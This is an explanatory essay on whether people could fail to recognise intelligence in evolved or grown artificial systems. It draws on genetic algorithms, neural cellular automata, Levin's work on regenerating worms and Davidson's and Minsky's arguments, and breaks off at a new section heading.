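# Whether humans would recognise intelligence in evolved or grown AI systems

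## How machines are evolved or grown, and what the question asks

Some computer programs and robots are evolved or grown rather than designed part by part. Researchers in evolutionary computation and artificial life set up a process, such as repeated copying with random changes or growth from a simple rule, and let it run until it produces something useful or interesting. They may end up with a working controller or a simulated creature without knowing how it works, and sometimes without knowing everything it can do. Eiben and Smith point out in *From Evolutionary Computation to the Evolution of Things* that people similarly bred crops and animals for millennia before anyone understood heredity. With machines, the question is whether such a system could be intelligent without its makers noticing.

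### Evolution towards a score

An evolutionary algorithm copies candidate solutions with random changes and keeps those that score or survive best. The score comes from a fitness function, a formula or test that the experimenter chooses in advance. John Holland first described genetic algorithms, the best-known family, in the 1960s, and *Genetic Algorithms* (Mitchell, 1995) gives the standard recipe. The experimenter writes each candidate as a string of bits and starts with a random population. The program scores every string and picks parents at random, with higher-scoring strings more likely to be chosen. It then replaces the population with altered copies of the parents and repeats the process, typically for 50 to 500 generations or more.

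A population of four six-bit strings is enough to show one round. Let the score be the number of ones in the string, a standard test function which *Optimal Mutation Rates for the (1+λ) EA on OneMax* (2020) calls OneMax. Let each string's chance of selection be proportional to its score, and let each bit of a copy flip with probability one in six. One possible outcome is this:

| Parent | Score | Chance per draw | Copies drawn | Copies after mutation | New scores |
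|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101101 | 4 | 40% | 2 | 111101, 101101 | 5, 4 |
| 110100 | 3 | 30% | 1 | 010100 | 2 |
| 010010 | 2 | 20% | 1 | 010011 | 3 |
| 000100 | 1 | 10% | 0 | none | none |

The average score rises from 2.5 to 3.5 and the best from 4 to 5. The mutations are random, so the direction comes from selection. One of the three flips makes a string worse, and a random flip is more likely to lower than raise the score of a string that already has four ones out of six.

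A procedure this blind can still be fast. A theorem in *Theory of Stochastic Drift* (2024) covers a version with one parent and one copy, in which the copy replaces the parent whenever it scores at least as well. If *s* of the *n* bits are still wrong, the chance that a mutation corrects one of them and changes nothing else is at least *s*/(*en*), where *e* is about 2.718. The average wait for the next improvement is therefore at most *en*/*s* copies, and the sum of these waits grows roughly as *n* log *n*. For 100 bits, the sum is about 1,400 copies. Guessing whole strings at random would take about 10³⁰ tries on average.

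Most genetic algorithms also recombine parents. In Mitchell's example, 10000100 and 11111111 swap tails after the third position, yielding 10011111 and 11100100. The string can also encode instructions for producing a solution. Mitchell describes a robot that must cross a room in at most 100 moves. Each move is encoded in two bits, so a route takes 200 bits, and its fitness is based on how far from the exit the robot stops after following it. Eiben and Smith note that only the translation from string to candidate and the fitness function depend on the problem. The rest of the algorithm can be the same for antennas and drug molecules.

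People can evolve a machine without understanding how it works, because the algorithm generates and tests candidates and nobody needs to know why any of them succeed. An experimenter who reads the winning string learns that it scored well, but not why. Eiben and Smith consider it an advantage that the method finds effective solutions human designers would not have thought of. That unfamiliarity also makes the solutions hard to understand.

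### Growth from local rules

A developmental process builds a structure from local rules that its parts follow, as an embryo grows from cells. The simplest artificial case is the cellular automaton, which John von Neumann and Stanislaw Ulam studied in the 1940s. It consists of a grid of cells, each in one of a few states, and a rule that fixes a cell's next state from its own state and those of its neighbours. Take a row of cells and the rule that a cell becomes 1 if exactly one of its two neighbours is 1, and otherwise becomes 0. From a single 1 the row develops as follows:

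```
000010000
000101000
001000100
010101010
```

On a wider row, the pattern forms triangles nested inside triangles. Nothing in the rule refers to triangles, and most people would not foresee them from reading it.

In a neural cellular automaton, every cell runs the same small neural network instead of a hand-written rule. A neural network is a chain of simple arithmetic operations with adjustable numbers called parameters. In *Differentiable Model of Morphogenesis* (2020), Alexander Mordvintsev of Google, the developmental biologist Michael Levin of Tufts University and two colleagues grew pictures this way from a single cell. According to Quanta Magazine (2025), the collaboration began with an email from Levin, who wondered whether a technique for visualising opaque neural networks might also help make sense of organisms.

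Each cell in their model holds 16 numbers. Three give its visible colour, one marks whether it is alive, and the other twelve have no assigned meaning. At each step, a cell takes in its own numbers and how they vary across the surrounding three-by-three block, passes this information through a network of about 8,000 parameters, and adds the result to its numbers. During training, a random half of the cells skip each step, so the cells do not all update together. The researchers ran the grid from one seed cell, compared the outcome with a target picture such as a lizard, and adjusted the network to reduce the difference.

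The first rules grew the picture but could not keep it stable. Some patterns died away and others never stopped growing. So the researchers also trained the network on patterns left by earlier runs, until the target became a state to which the grid returned. When they cut pieces out of a finished lizard, it largely regrew them, although its training had included no damage. Two other patterns, trained with the same settings, reacted differently to the same cuts. The researchers made these cuts to find out which rule could repair damage. *Transient State Reorganization and Cell Differentiation* (2026) still describes analyses of the internal dynamics of such patterns as rare.

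A system can be both evolved and grown. Growth builds a structure from parameters, which either an evolutionary algorithm or gradient descent can find. *Regenerating Soft Robots through Neural Cellular Automata* (2021) reports that researchers have used both methods to find the rules of neural cellular automata. The lizard's rule came from gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network. Gradient descent calculates which small change to each parameter would lower the error, then makes all those changes together. An evolutionary algorithm needs only a score for each finished candidate.

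### Evolution without a target

The bit strings, the robot and the lizard all had a target. Open-ended evolution is artificial evolution with no fixed target, meant to keep producing new forms. It is modelled on the biosphere. *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution* (Packard, Bedau and colleagues, 2019) said that no artificial system had yet matched the biosphere's continuing inventiveness. Nobody scores organisms in nature. Those that propagate go on existing and the others disappear.

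Gregor and Besse (2021), in *Self-Organizing Intelligent Matter*, argue that a target tends to reduce this variety to a few winners, and that even an obvious target can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, if the experimenter rewards reproduction, a predator may do best by killing its young to bear more. In one of their simulations, 1,600 small neural networks move about a grid. They need nothing to survive, and no score ranks them. But moving brings in energy, and a network with more energy can copy its parameters onto one with less. Networks that gathered energy spread through the population, though Gregor and Besse had never made energy a goal.

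A fitness function is a written record of what the makers selected for, so it gives an observer somewhere to start. Anyone who reads the robot's fitness function knows that the robot's moves serve to reach the exit, and can check how well they do so. The function does not show how the system works or what else it can do (healing was not part of the lizard's target). Open-ended evolution provides no such record, so the observer has to work out from behaviour alone what, if anything, the behaviour achieves. The observer may even have to decide what counts as an individual, because Gregor and Besse want individuals to emerge from the simulation rather than be written into its code.

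Packard and colleagues also point out that researchers can gather statistics only on kinds of things they have specified beforehand, so they may miss a new kind. Novelty alone is a poor guide too. They discuss a model by Arend Hintze that endlessly produces new entities that are statistically much the same.

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, respond by building the observer into the definition. Their observer watches a system's products up to time *t* and predicts the product of a later time *T*, with an error ℓ(*t*, *T*). The system is novel if, for every *t* and every later *T*, there is a still later *T*′ with

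E[ℓ(*t*, *T*′)] > E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)],

so that something harder to predict always lies ahead. It is learnable if, whenever *t* < *t*′ < *T*,

E[ℓ(*t*′, *T*)] < E[ℓ(*t*, *T*)],

so that longer watching always helps. An open-ended system is both. A television that shows random noise fails on novelty once the observer has learned its statistics, and one that jumps between unrelated channels fails on learnability. Hughes and colleagues illustrate the dependence on the observer with a machine that designs aircraft. A student of engineering finds its designs new and can learn from them, a mouse cannot learn from them, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace may find nothing new. On this definition humans could stand where the mouse stands, and take for noise what a better observer would find full of structure.

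However, a system can meet the definition and still have a target. Hughes and colleagues count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, as open-ended within its game, even though it was trained with the fixed aim of winning. The lack of a target, rather than endless novelty, leaves an observer without a clue to a system's purpose.

### What the question asks

The question is whether observers could fail to recognise that an evolved or grown artificial system meets a given criterion of intelligence, even when they can watch it, test it and read its code. The answer may depend on the criterion, the observers and the tests. Researchers disagree about the criterion, but most proposals concern reaching goals or solving problems under varied conditions.

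That separates intelligence, at least provisionally, from complexity, which is how much structure a thing has or how hard it is to describe. A storm is complex but solves no obvious problem, while a simple thermostat reliably holds a temperature. Intelligence is also distinct from life. *Alien life* (Boden, 2003) takes metabolism as one criterion for life and distinguishes three senses of metabolism. The weakest counts virtual creatures in a computer's electronics as alive, a stricter one admits only some robots, and the strictest requires a body that produces and maintains itself through exchanges of energy, which rules out both. None of the three requires solving problems. Consciousness is different again, because it depends on whether there is anything it is like to be the system. The question here is whether people would overlook a system's abilities, which is a different mistake from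 overlooking its experiences.

### How an observer can go wrong

Psychologists and linguists distinguish competence, what a system can do, from performance, what it does on a given test. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, stress that either can occur without the other, since a student can pass a test by cheating or panic and fail despite knowing the material. Two of the ways to miss intelligence come from their analysis of language models.

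A test may not elicit an ability that the subject has. An animal may fail the mirror test, which requires it to notice a mark on its own body, because it does not care about the mark. Millière and Rathkopf also describe a study in which people outperformed language models on deeply nested sentences, but the people had received instructions and practice that the models had not. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few worked examples, they did as well as the people or better. Similarly, an observer would have had to damage the lizard to see it heal.

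An observer's criterion may also rule out real competence in any system that does not work as humans do, however well it performs. Millière and Rathkopf call this "mechanistic chauvinism". Their counterexample is a network that has learned a general method of addition unlike the human one. They would still deny competence to a giant table of memorised sums, because it could not handle a new sum. On their view, competence requires a general method but not a humanlike one.

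Language models have a clear boundary and usually a task stated in words. Evolved and grown systems may have neither, so an observer may also miss their intelligence by failing to identify the right system or the right goal. Someone who followed a single cell of the lizard would see 16 numbers changing and no sign of repair, however much they tested that cell, because only the whole pattern returns to a shape.

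All of these produce misses, or failures to see intelligence that is there. The opposite error is a false alarm, seeing intelligence that is not there. For language models, *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts anthropomorphism, reading human traits into a system too easily, with its opposite, which the primatologist Frans de Waal called anthropodenial. Changing a test's threshold reduces one error but increases the other. Suppose that 10 of 100 evolved systems are intelligent by some agreed criterion, and that a test flags 8 of them along with 9 of the other 90. It makes two misses and nine false alarms, so more than half of its 17 positive results are wrong. A more lenient threshold might catch 9 of the 10 but flag 27 of the other 90. Reducing both errors takes a test that better distinguishes intelligent systems from the rest.

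There are four positions on whether humans would recognise intelligence in evolved or grown AI systems. The first is that they would probably miss it, because they look for behaviour and goals that resemble their own. The second is that real intelligence would be recognisable, because success across many different conditions leaves evidence that any careful observer can test. The third is that no line separates intelligence from complexity, so there may be no definite fact for an observer to miss. The fourth is that humans are more likely to see intelligence that isn't there than to miss it, because people see purposes and minds in things that have none.

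## The case that humans would miss it

Michael Levin, who helped to grow the lizard, argues that people overlook intelligence in unfamiliar forms. He and several co-authors work in a research programme called diverse intelligence, which looks for problem-solving in systems such as cells, tissues and machines. This work requires a criterion of intelligence that doesn't refer to brains or humans, and Levin takes his from the psychologist William James.

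### A fixed end and varying means

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), James compared iron filings with Romeo. Filings fly towards a magnet, but if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever instead of going round it. Romeo, blocked by a wall, climbs it or finds another way to Juliet. Similarly, air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, whereas a frog explores until it gets out under the rim. Romeo can change his path to reach a fixed end, while the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing is in the way. James made the pursuit of future ends, with a choice of means, the "mark and criterion" of mentality.

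James's comparison also suggests an experiment, which is to block a system's usual route to a state it usually reaches and see whether it gets there another way. Physiologists had already tried this on frogs. When they put acid on a headless frog's right knee, the frog wiped it off with its right foot. When they then amputated that foot, the frog often used the left one. Pflüger and Lewes argued that if the acid had merely triggered a movement, the frog would only have moved its stump through the air, as some frogs did. James left open whether their conclusion followed.

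Levin keeps this test but drops part of what James meant by it. James thought that an intelligent agent's idea of the end helps to determine its action. He also noted that most people put growth, digestion and bodily development down to automatic mechanism, however useful the results. In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Pezzulo and Levin (2026) use "goal" in a weaker sense, for any preferred state that a system steers towards. A thermostat has a goal in this sense, though it has no idea of one. Critics object that this stretches psychological words too far, but it allows Pezzulo and Levin to apply James's test to the growing body.

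### Problems outside ordinary space

Romeo's wall is an obstacle in three-dimensional space, where people are used to seeing obstacles. A problem space is a more general idea. When someone describes a system's behaviour as a search for certain states, the problem space is the set of states the system can be in and the moves between them. Pezzulo and Levin list several problem spaces besides physical movement, including the chemical states of a cell, the patterns of active and inactive genes, and the possible shapes of a body.

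The newt kidney tubule is an example of a solution in the space of shapes. In cross-section, a tubule normally consists of 8 to 10 cells arranged around a hollow. Biologists can produce newts with extra copies of the genome in every cell, which makes the cells larger. Fewer cells then form a tubule of the same structure. When the cells are enormous, a single one bends round on itself to form the tubule, leaving a hollow in the middle. The end result stays the same, but the means change from communication among many cells to the bending of one cell's internal skeleton.

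Chis-Ciure and Levin claim in *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0* that human observers are "primed to notice" intelligence in medium-sized objects that move at medium speeds through three-dimensional space, a description that fits a foraging crow but not a tubule. The newts suggest that problem-solving happens where people seldom look, but only experiments on people could establish the claim about what they notice.

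Levin supports the other half with examples from his own profession. In a Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for Michael Levin*), he says that most specialists in regenerative medicine would call it crazy to prompt cells to build a limb instead of controlling their molecules one by one. He says his group found new abilities in living tissue because it used methods from behavioural science that nobody had tried there. On his account, a researcher who uses only voltmeters and rulers will find only mechanisms. He calls the general failing "mind blindness". *Machine Psychometrics* (Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin, 2026) uses the term for dismissing an AI system's psychological organisation because it differs from that of living things.

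This worry could easily apply to evolved and grown programs. Observers could see the lizard repair itself because its cells had colours. If a pattern had restored itself only in the cells' twelve unassigned numbers, an observer would not have noticed.

### The size of a goal

An observer also has to look on the right scale. Levin uses the term "cognitive light cone" for the size of the largest goal that a system can pursue. Sensory range doesn't count, so the James Webb telescope's enormous reach does not give it a large light cone. Levin imagines a bacterium whose goals cover 10 or 20 micrometres, with about 20 minutes of memory and perhaps five minutes of anticipation. A dog's goals may extend several hundred yards, but not to what happens two towns away in three weeks' time. A human can work towards something that will happen after their own death.

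Besides space and time, Pezzulo and Levin include the complexity of the goals and the variety of means available as dimensions, and they point out that a system can be strong in one and weak in another. A honeybee navigates over a large area but may have little grasp of the past or future. A group can also have a larger cone than its members. Each cell in a salamander regulates things like its own acidity and metabolism. Together the cells regrow a lost limb with the right number of fingers and then stop, although no single cell has any representation of a finger.

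Lex Fridman, the interviewer, objected that one could say bacteria had the goal of creating human civilisation, since they played a part in its history. Levin replied that only an intervention can show that something has a goal. If someone stopped bacteria from becoming more complex, and the bacteria went on feeding without trying to get round the barrier, then complexity was not their goal.

The reply rules out the fanciful goal, but it also shows how people could miss a real one, because an experimenter can block only a goal that somebody has thought of. If an evolved program took a million steps to restore some internal state, and its makers watched it for only a thousand, they would have no reason to put a barrier in its way. People are probably best at guessing goals on a scale close to their own, though Levin's examples do not measure this.

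### Worms that grow barium-proof heads

Levin's most striking example of a solution that nobody could see by watching comes from planarian flatworms. Barium chloride blocks the channels that carry potassium in and out of cells, and a planarian placed in it soon loses its head. While still in the barium chloride, the worm grows a new head that tolerates barium. Pezzulo and Levin emphasise that the species had not faced this stress in its history, and that the worms changed the activity of only a handful of genes out of tens of thousands.

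The original experiment pooled genetic material from many worms, which hid any differences between them, and did not separate the effects of barium from those of growing a head. Kapsetaki, Landsberger and Levin (2026) addressed both problems in a preprint, *Transcriptional Profiling of Planarian Regeneration Habituating to Physiological Stressor*. They kept 50 worms singly in barium chloride and 35 in spring water. After 23 days they measured gene activity in 12 worms that had regrown heads in barium, six undisturbed worms, and six that had regrown from tail pieces in plain water.

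The barium worms differed from the undisturbed ones in the activity of 132 of 39,721 genes, with 69 more active and 63 less. The worms regrown from tails differed in 1,853. Only 42 genes appeared on both lists, so the response to barium was not just ordinary regrowth. Some of the more active genes regulate the movement of ions, the charged particles that barium disturbs. Others are immune genes, which Kapsetaki and colleagues suggest may have been responding to bacteria feeding on the decayed heads.

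If every gene could become more active, become less active or stay the same, there would be 3 to the power 39,721 combinations, a number with about 19,000 digits. No worm could find one that worked by trying them at random. Levin describes the worm's response as problem-solving in the space of gene activity. But genes work in linked groups, so the worm may have had far fewer options, and some older response to disturbed ions might also happen to work against barium.

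The results do not show whether the worms searched for an answer or relied on a fixed mechanism. Ten of the 12 worms had similar patterns of gene activity, which might result from either a good search or a fixed mechanism. The other two may form a second group, but it is too small for confidence. Following one worm's gene activity from day to day would help distinguish the two explanations, but the measurement destroys the worm. Some worms also died in the solution, and Kapsetaki and colleagues collected only those that had fully regrown, so the sample does not show how the failures differed.

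The flatworm case is much stronger as an example of something easy to overlook. The researchers counted a worm as fully regrown only when it looked the same as an untreated one, so anyone who first saw the worms on day 23 would have thought they were ordinary flatworms.

### Concepts from one planet

Levin thinks better methods would cure mind blindness, but the philosopher Lee F. Werth offered no cure in *The Anthropocentric Predicament and the Search for Extra‐terrestrial Intelligence* (1998). He drew on evolutionary biology, Friedrich Nietzsche's ideas, and Immanuel Kant's argument that space, time and causality are forms that the human mind brings to experience. Werth concluded that human concepts and perspectives are hopelessly "earthbound". He argued that humans would not recognise intelligence that evolved on another planet unless evolution there happened to repeat the history of life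 on Earth. He thought it absurd to expect recognisable minds just because a planet had a history similar to Earth's.

A concept can apply beyond the place where it originated. Humans developed arithmetic on Earth, and they can use it to count Jupiter's moons. Werth therefore also has to claim that alien intelligence would share too little with human intelligence for any human concept to identify it. That claim is harder to defend for evolved programs than for aliens, because people build the computers the programs run on and often define the score used to select them. Among evolved programs, it is most plausible for those produced by open-ended evolution in a simulated world with unfamiliar physics and no score, where an observer would have the fewest clues.

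Denise Herzing, who studies wild dolphins, tried to judge intelligence by a less human-centred standard. In *Profiling nonhuman intelligence* (2014), she asked experts to rate dolphins, octopuses, bees, microbes and machines on five indicators. Each indicator had four attributes scored from 1 to 10, for a maximum of 40 per indicator.

| Indicator | What the experts scored | High scores besides dolphins |
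|---|---|---|
| Encephalization quotient | Brain-to-body ratio, neural density, neural complexity, folding of the brain | Octopuses, machines |
| Communication signals | Senses used, natural repertoire, information content, symbols or synchrony | Octopuses, bees, machines |
| Individual complexity | Personality, role of the individual, leadership, flexibility of roles | None reported |
| Social complexity | Group living, alliances, variation in networks, social learning | Bees, microbes, machines |
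| Interspecies interaction | Natural relationships, altruism across species, sensory gap to humans, capacity for enculturation | Microbes |

Herzing scores intelligence on separate indicators and does not combine them into a single rank. A bee scores low for its brain but high for its signals and social life. This helps with one way humans could miss intelligence, since a system can stand out on one indicator without resembling a human on the others.

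Herzing admits that the profile still depends on human observers. One attribute is the sensory gap to humans, so the profile partly measures how close something is to people. Her experts also had trouble deciding what in an insect should count as a brain, and whether a mirror is a fair test for a dolphin, which relies on sound. Only seven people helped with the scoring, and all AI systems shared one profile. An evolved program would be even harder to rate. The lizard has no brain to compare with its body, and an expert could reasonably call its 16 numbers per cell either a signal or a physical state.

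### Where the intelligent thing begins and ends

All these tests assume that the observer has found the thing to be tested. This is easy with an animal, because its skin marks its boundary. In an evolving system, the intelligent unit might be a single program, a population, a lineage, or the evolutionary process itself. Chis-Ciure and Levin find the same difficulty in living bodies. They describe molecular pathways, cells, organs and swarms as agents nested inside one another, where a larger unit may be solving a problem that its parts have no information about.

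The six-bit strings described earlier show how much depends on the choice. A single string's score never changes, but its lineage and the population can improve. If the experimenter forces the first bit of every string to be 0, the population can no longer reach a perfect score, but it can still improve through the other five bits, so it passes a modest version of James's test. If the experimenter instead starts to reward zeros, the same algorithm will drive the strings in the opposite direction. The algorithm can therefore work towards either goal, while a given population is heading for one of them. Somebody who examined the strings one at a time would correctly report that none of them solves problems, but would miss the population's improvement.

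An observer looking for intelligence has to decide which group of parts to examine. In Gregor and Besse's simulation, any group among the 1,600 networks might be the unit, and there are 2 to the power 1,600 such groups, a number with 482 digits. Levin suggests in an interview that people call a thing alive to the extent that its light cone, the scale of the goals it can pursue, is larger than those of its parts. An observer could use the same rule to narrow the search, by looking for groups that restore states their members cannot restore alone. The group's boundary may still change during the search. In Levin's account of cancer, cells that lose their connections to the rest of the body return to the small goals of a single cell and treat the body as their environment.

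### Evolution itself as a candidate

Arjonilla and Kobayashi (2019), in *The Anthropocentrism of Intelligence*, argue that the evolutionary process is intelligent. They object to a "Ptolemaic" picture with human intelligence at the centre, and propose a "Copernican" one in which human ingenuity and evolution are both examples of general intelligence. They define general intelligence as the fulfilment of goals, because they think any narrower definition would make it less general.

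Arjonilla and Kobayashi base their comparison of evolution with intelligence on a two-stage account of free will, in which a person first conceives of alternative futures, with some help from chance, and then selects one. In evolution, mutation produces the alternatives and natural selection chooses among them. They count genetic algorithms as neglected evidence that evolution is intelligent, along with the old argument that living things look designed. Evolution uses no language or internal representations, so they conclude that general intelligence requires neither. They add that the line between an agent and its environment is artificial, and that researchers should treat the two as one unit. That would remove the problem of where to draw the boundary, but an observer would then have to assess the whole simulation.

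They concede that representations have advantages. Planning and reasoning save resources and help with extrapolation and with goals that allow only one attempt. Evolution is poorly suited to such goals because it works through many attempts, most of which fail.

Arjonilla and Kobayashi also hold that reaching a goal faster brings a system no closer to general intelligence. This weakens their case more than the concession does. Random guessing would also find a string of 100 ones eventually, though far more slowly than the simple evolutionary method described earlier. If speed is irrelevant, random guessing is as intelligent as evolution, and observers have little intelligence to miss. Chis-Ciure and Levin avoid this result by measuring intelligence as how much more efficient a search is than a random one. James's criterion raises a separate difficulty because it requires a fixed end. A genetic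 algorithm has one, but the experimenter supplied it, and natural selection has none.

The argument for intelligence is stronger for a lineage than for evolution in general. The World Economic Forum's *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* (2016) compares networks of genes with neural networks. Learning changes the connections in a neural network in ways that increase reward, and natural selection changes the connections between genes in ways that increase fitness. A lineage could therefore get better at evolving without foresight, much as a neural network gets better at solving problems. Testing any one organism would not reveal this improvement. An observer would have to give earlier and later members of the lineage the same new problem and compare how quickly their descendants solved it.

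### What past misses can show

Scientists have missed intelligence before, even in close relatives. For decades, gibbons did badly in experiments that required them to pull in food with a string or a stick. The experimenters had laid the tools on a flat surface. Gibbons' long, hooked fingers and low-set thumbs are suited to swinging through trees but make it hard to pick up objects that are lying flat. In 1967, the psychologist Benjamin Beck raised the strings to the animals' shoulder height, and the gibbons pulled in the food.

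Elephants had similar trouble with mirrors. Daniel Povinelli reported in 1989 that two Asian elephants used a mirror to find hidden food but failed the mirror test with a mark on the body. The mirror was small for an elephant and out of the animals' reach. In 2006, Joshua Plotnik, Frans de Waal and Diana Reiss gave three elephants at the Bronx Zoo a mirror 2.5 metres square, which they could walk up to and touch. One of them repeatedly touched a white cross on her head that she could see only in the mirror. This is weaker evidence than the gibbons provide, because the other two elephants failed and the second team tested different animals, so the mirror's size may not explain the whole difference.

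Millière and Rathkopf call this kind of mistake auxiliary oversight. The observer overlooks a condition that makes a subject fail but is unrelated to the ability being tested. They distinguish it from mechanistic chauvinism, the bias against nonhuman methods. For language models, they say such conditions include a test's extra demands, too little room for computation, and interference from another process inside the model.

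Auxiliary oversight applies readily to evolved and grown systems. The lizard needs many steps to repair a wound, so someone who checks it a few steps after cutting it will conclude that it cannot heal. Mechanistic chauvinism applies only partly, because it requires a performance that the observer already accepts as successful. The makers of an evolved robot can see that it reached the exit and then argue about whether its method was intelligent. In open-ended evolution, observers may not notice that anything has succeeded.

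Mistakes of this kind clearly happen, but it is harder to say how often they last. The gibbon and elephant cases are known because someone corrected the mistake. A list of ten corrected misses would look the same whether there had been ten misses in all or a thousand, so these cases show neither that scientists generally find their errors nor that others remain undiscovered. Levin's examples have the same limitation. Each newt and flatworm is in the literature because someone recognised what it was doing, which counts against the idea that people are unable to see such things. Werth could reply that these animals do not test his claim, because they share a planet and a distant ancestry with their observers.

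The people who corrected the animal studies also knew that gibbons want food and how they use their hands. The makers of an evolved program may know nothing comparable about its needs. But they can copy the program, restart it from the same state and record every step, which nobody can do with a flatworm.

Researchers can retest a program only if they still have it. The second elephant study was possible seventeen years after the first because there were still elephants to test. An evolutionary algorithm discards most of its candidates within a generation or so, and nobody can test them again unless someone has saved them.

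## The case that real intelligence would be recognisable

People who think real intelligence would be recognisable can point out that better tests eventually revealed what gibbons and elephants could do. But they need a reason to expect the same of systems that share no ancestry with humans. One possible reason is that every problem-solver works under limits that push it towards ideas that humans share. Another is that calling something a mind implies that somebody could make sense of what it does.

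### A few ideas that any search would find

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, argued in *Communication with Alien Intelligence* (1985) that humans could converse with aliens who wanted to cooperate, because both would think in similar ways. All problem-solvers have limited space, time and materials, and Minsky thought they could manage these only by representing objects, causes and goals. The features of a scene with 50 features can combine in about a quadrillion ways, so a creature that stored whole scenes would never meet the same one twice and could learn nothing from experience. Dividing the scene into objects makes some of the combinations predictable.

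This explains why aliens would need ideas of this kind, but not why their ideas would match human ones. For that, Minsky relied on what he called sparseness, the idea that when two fairly simple processes produce similar results, they usually turn out to be identical. His evidence came from Turing machines, minimal computers that each follow a short list of rules for reading and writing symbols. He and his student Daniel Bobrow went through the first few thousand possible machines. Some stopped, many erased their input, and most fell into endless loops. The few that did anything interesting all counted, in effect, by repeatedly lengthening a string of symbols by one. Minsky thought a different way of counting would appear only among far more complicated machines, so a mind that started with simple processes would find ordinary counting first.

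Sparseness follows from how few short programs there are. There are about a million strings of 20 bits and about 10³⁰ strings of 100 bits. If it takes 100 bits to record a behaviour, at most about one behaviour in 10²⁴ can have a 20-bit program of its own. A slight change to a simple behaviour will therefore almost always produce one with no simple program. Minsky's example is arithmetic. Trying to leave out the number 4 means making 2 plus 2 equal 5, which makes 5 an even number, and repairing all the consequences only renames the numbers. Making 139 equal to 145 also makes 6 equal to 0 and 4 plus 5 equal to 3, so nobody could use such a system to keep track of real things.

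Minsky called his own arguments "very weak", and the experiment covers only small Turing machines. An evolutionary algorithm alters candidates in a format that the experimenter has chosen, rather than going through programs from the simplest upwards. Some formats can't express the ideas Minsky had in mind. The robot described earlier, for example, will never evolve a way to count, because its route is a list of 100 moves. Sparseness is more relevant to evolved programs that can compute anything and are penalised for complexity. Even then, Minsky expected sparseness to fail for complicated ideas, which have many workable variants. He also accepted that beings far more advanced than humans might have concerns that humans could not understand.

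Minsky held that speed distinguishes intelligence, which gives observers a test that requires no shared ideas. Evolution took about a trillion bird-years to produce flight, while people took hundreds of person-years. For the same reason, he denied that coral animals are intelligent, although they build structures larger than the pyramids. By this test, evolution is a poor candidate for intelligence, contrary to Arjonilla and Kobayashi. An evolved program that solved new problems quickly would be a good candidate, and its makers could time it without knowing how it worked.

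### Selection in natural and artificial worlds

The zoologist Arik Kershenbaum reaches a similar conclusion by reasoning from natural selection. In an extract from *The Zoologist's Guide to the Galaxy* (2021) on Literary Hub, he argues that intelligent aliens must be able to associate actions with outcomes, as a dog learns that sitting brings food. Even bees can learn this way, and the ability clearly benefits any animal.

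Kershenbaum also argues that problem-solving evolves repeatedly. Chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows both make tools to extract insects, and the crows can use a short stick to fetch a longer one that reaches the food. The last common ancestor of chimpanzees and crows lived 320 million years ago, and most of its other descendants have no comparable skill. He infers that the two lineages evolved their intelligence separately.

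However, the two lineages may have built on the same foundation. If almost all animals can learn by association, their common ancestor probably could too. The comparison is good evidence that tool-making can evolve twice among animals with brains, but much weaker evidence about systems without brains. Even Kershenbaum writes that if intelligence consists of separate skills for separate problems, humans and aliens might be unable to recognise it in each other.

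It is also unclear whether his constraints apply to artificial selection in a simulated world. In another extract, *How Intelligent Could Life Be Without Natural Selection?* (Nautilus), Kershenbaum imagines intelligent robots that redesign their own offspring, such as robot gazelles that give their young longer legs without waiting for a lucky mutation. He argues that such robots would still face copying errors and trade-offs, and that some would exploit others whenever they benefited from it.

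In a simulation, these pressures exist only if the experimenter's rules produce them. Exploitation requires candidates that affect one another, like the networks in Gregor and Besse's simulation that overwrite weaker neighbours. An ordinary genetic algorithm scores each candidate separately, so none can exploit another. Trade-offs arise only if using a resource has a drawback. If candidates can use memory and computing time without penalty, Minsky's argument from limited resources is also much weaker. Learning helps only if conditions vary in ways that a fixed response cannot handle, so a robot that always crosses the same room can succeed with a memorised route.

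The case for convergence is therefore strongest for simulated worlds with rivals, limited resources and changing conditions. The makers of such a world have an advantage over someone looking for aliens because they wrote its physics, so they can work out many of the problems its inhabitants will face before deciding which abilities to look for.

### Interpretation as a condition of thought

Convergence is a prediction about what minds will be like, and it could be false. The philosopher Donald Davidson asked instead what could justify treating something as a speaker with beliefs. In *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974), he rejected the idea of a language, and with it a set of concepts, that nobody could translate into a familiar one.

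A quick argument for Davidson's conclusion is that any evidence that an activity could not be translated would also be evidence that it was not speech. He agreed, but thought that simply asserting this would make translatability part of the definition of language. So he looked for something else that could make an untranslatable activity a language.

Davidson considered the idea that a language organises the world or experience. Organising a closet means arranging the things in it, so a language that organises things must pick them out. If it picks out the same things as a human language, translation can begin. He also considered the idea that a language fits the evidence, and replied that a theory which fits all possible evidence is simply true. The alien language would then have to be largely true but untranslatable, and he argued that nobody understands truth in a language apart from translation.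 He relied on the logician Alfred Tarski, who required a theory of truth to yield, for each sentence, a statement such as "'Schnee ist weiss' is true if and only if snow is white", in which the second half translates the German sentence.

Davidson then considered languages that people can translate only in part. Suppose a friend sees a ketch sail past and calls it a "yawl", which is a similar type of boat. He may have misjudged the boat, or he may use the word differently. If he has good eyesight and a clear view, the second explanation is more plausible. Someone interpreting an unknown language knows neither the speakers' meanings nor their beliefs, so they have to begin by assuming that the speakers are right about most things, an assumption Davidson called charity. Because interpretation depends on charity, he concluded that nobody could be in a position to judge that others had radically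 different concepts or beliefs.

If Davidson is right, no evidence could show that an evolved system had thoughts if nobody could interpret it at all. But his argument is about speech, and about beliefs as finely distinguished as those people express in sentences. The lizard and the robot don't speak. A system might meet James's criterion of mentality, which was reaching a fixed end by varying means, without having any belief to translate.

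Davidson's reply to one objection also shows how much he relies on evidence. Suppose people could translate Saturnian and Saturnians could translate Plutonian, but people could not translate Plutonian. Davidson answered that people would then have to wonder whether they had misunderstood the Saturnians' apparent claim to be translating. That is a good reason for doubt, but the Saturnians might still be translating. The conclusion that no language is untranslatable for people depends on Davidson's further argument that truth makes no sense apart from translation.

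### Minds as patterns that improve prediction

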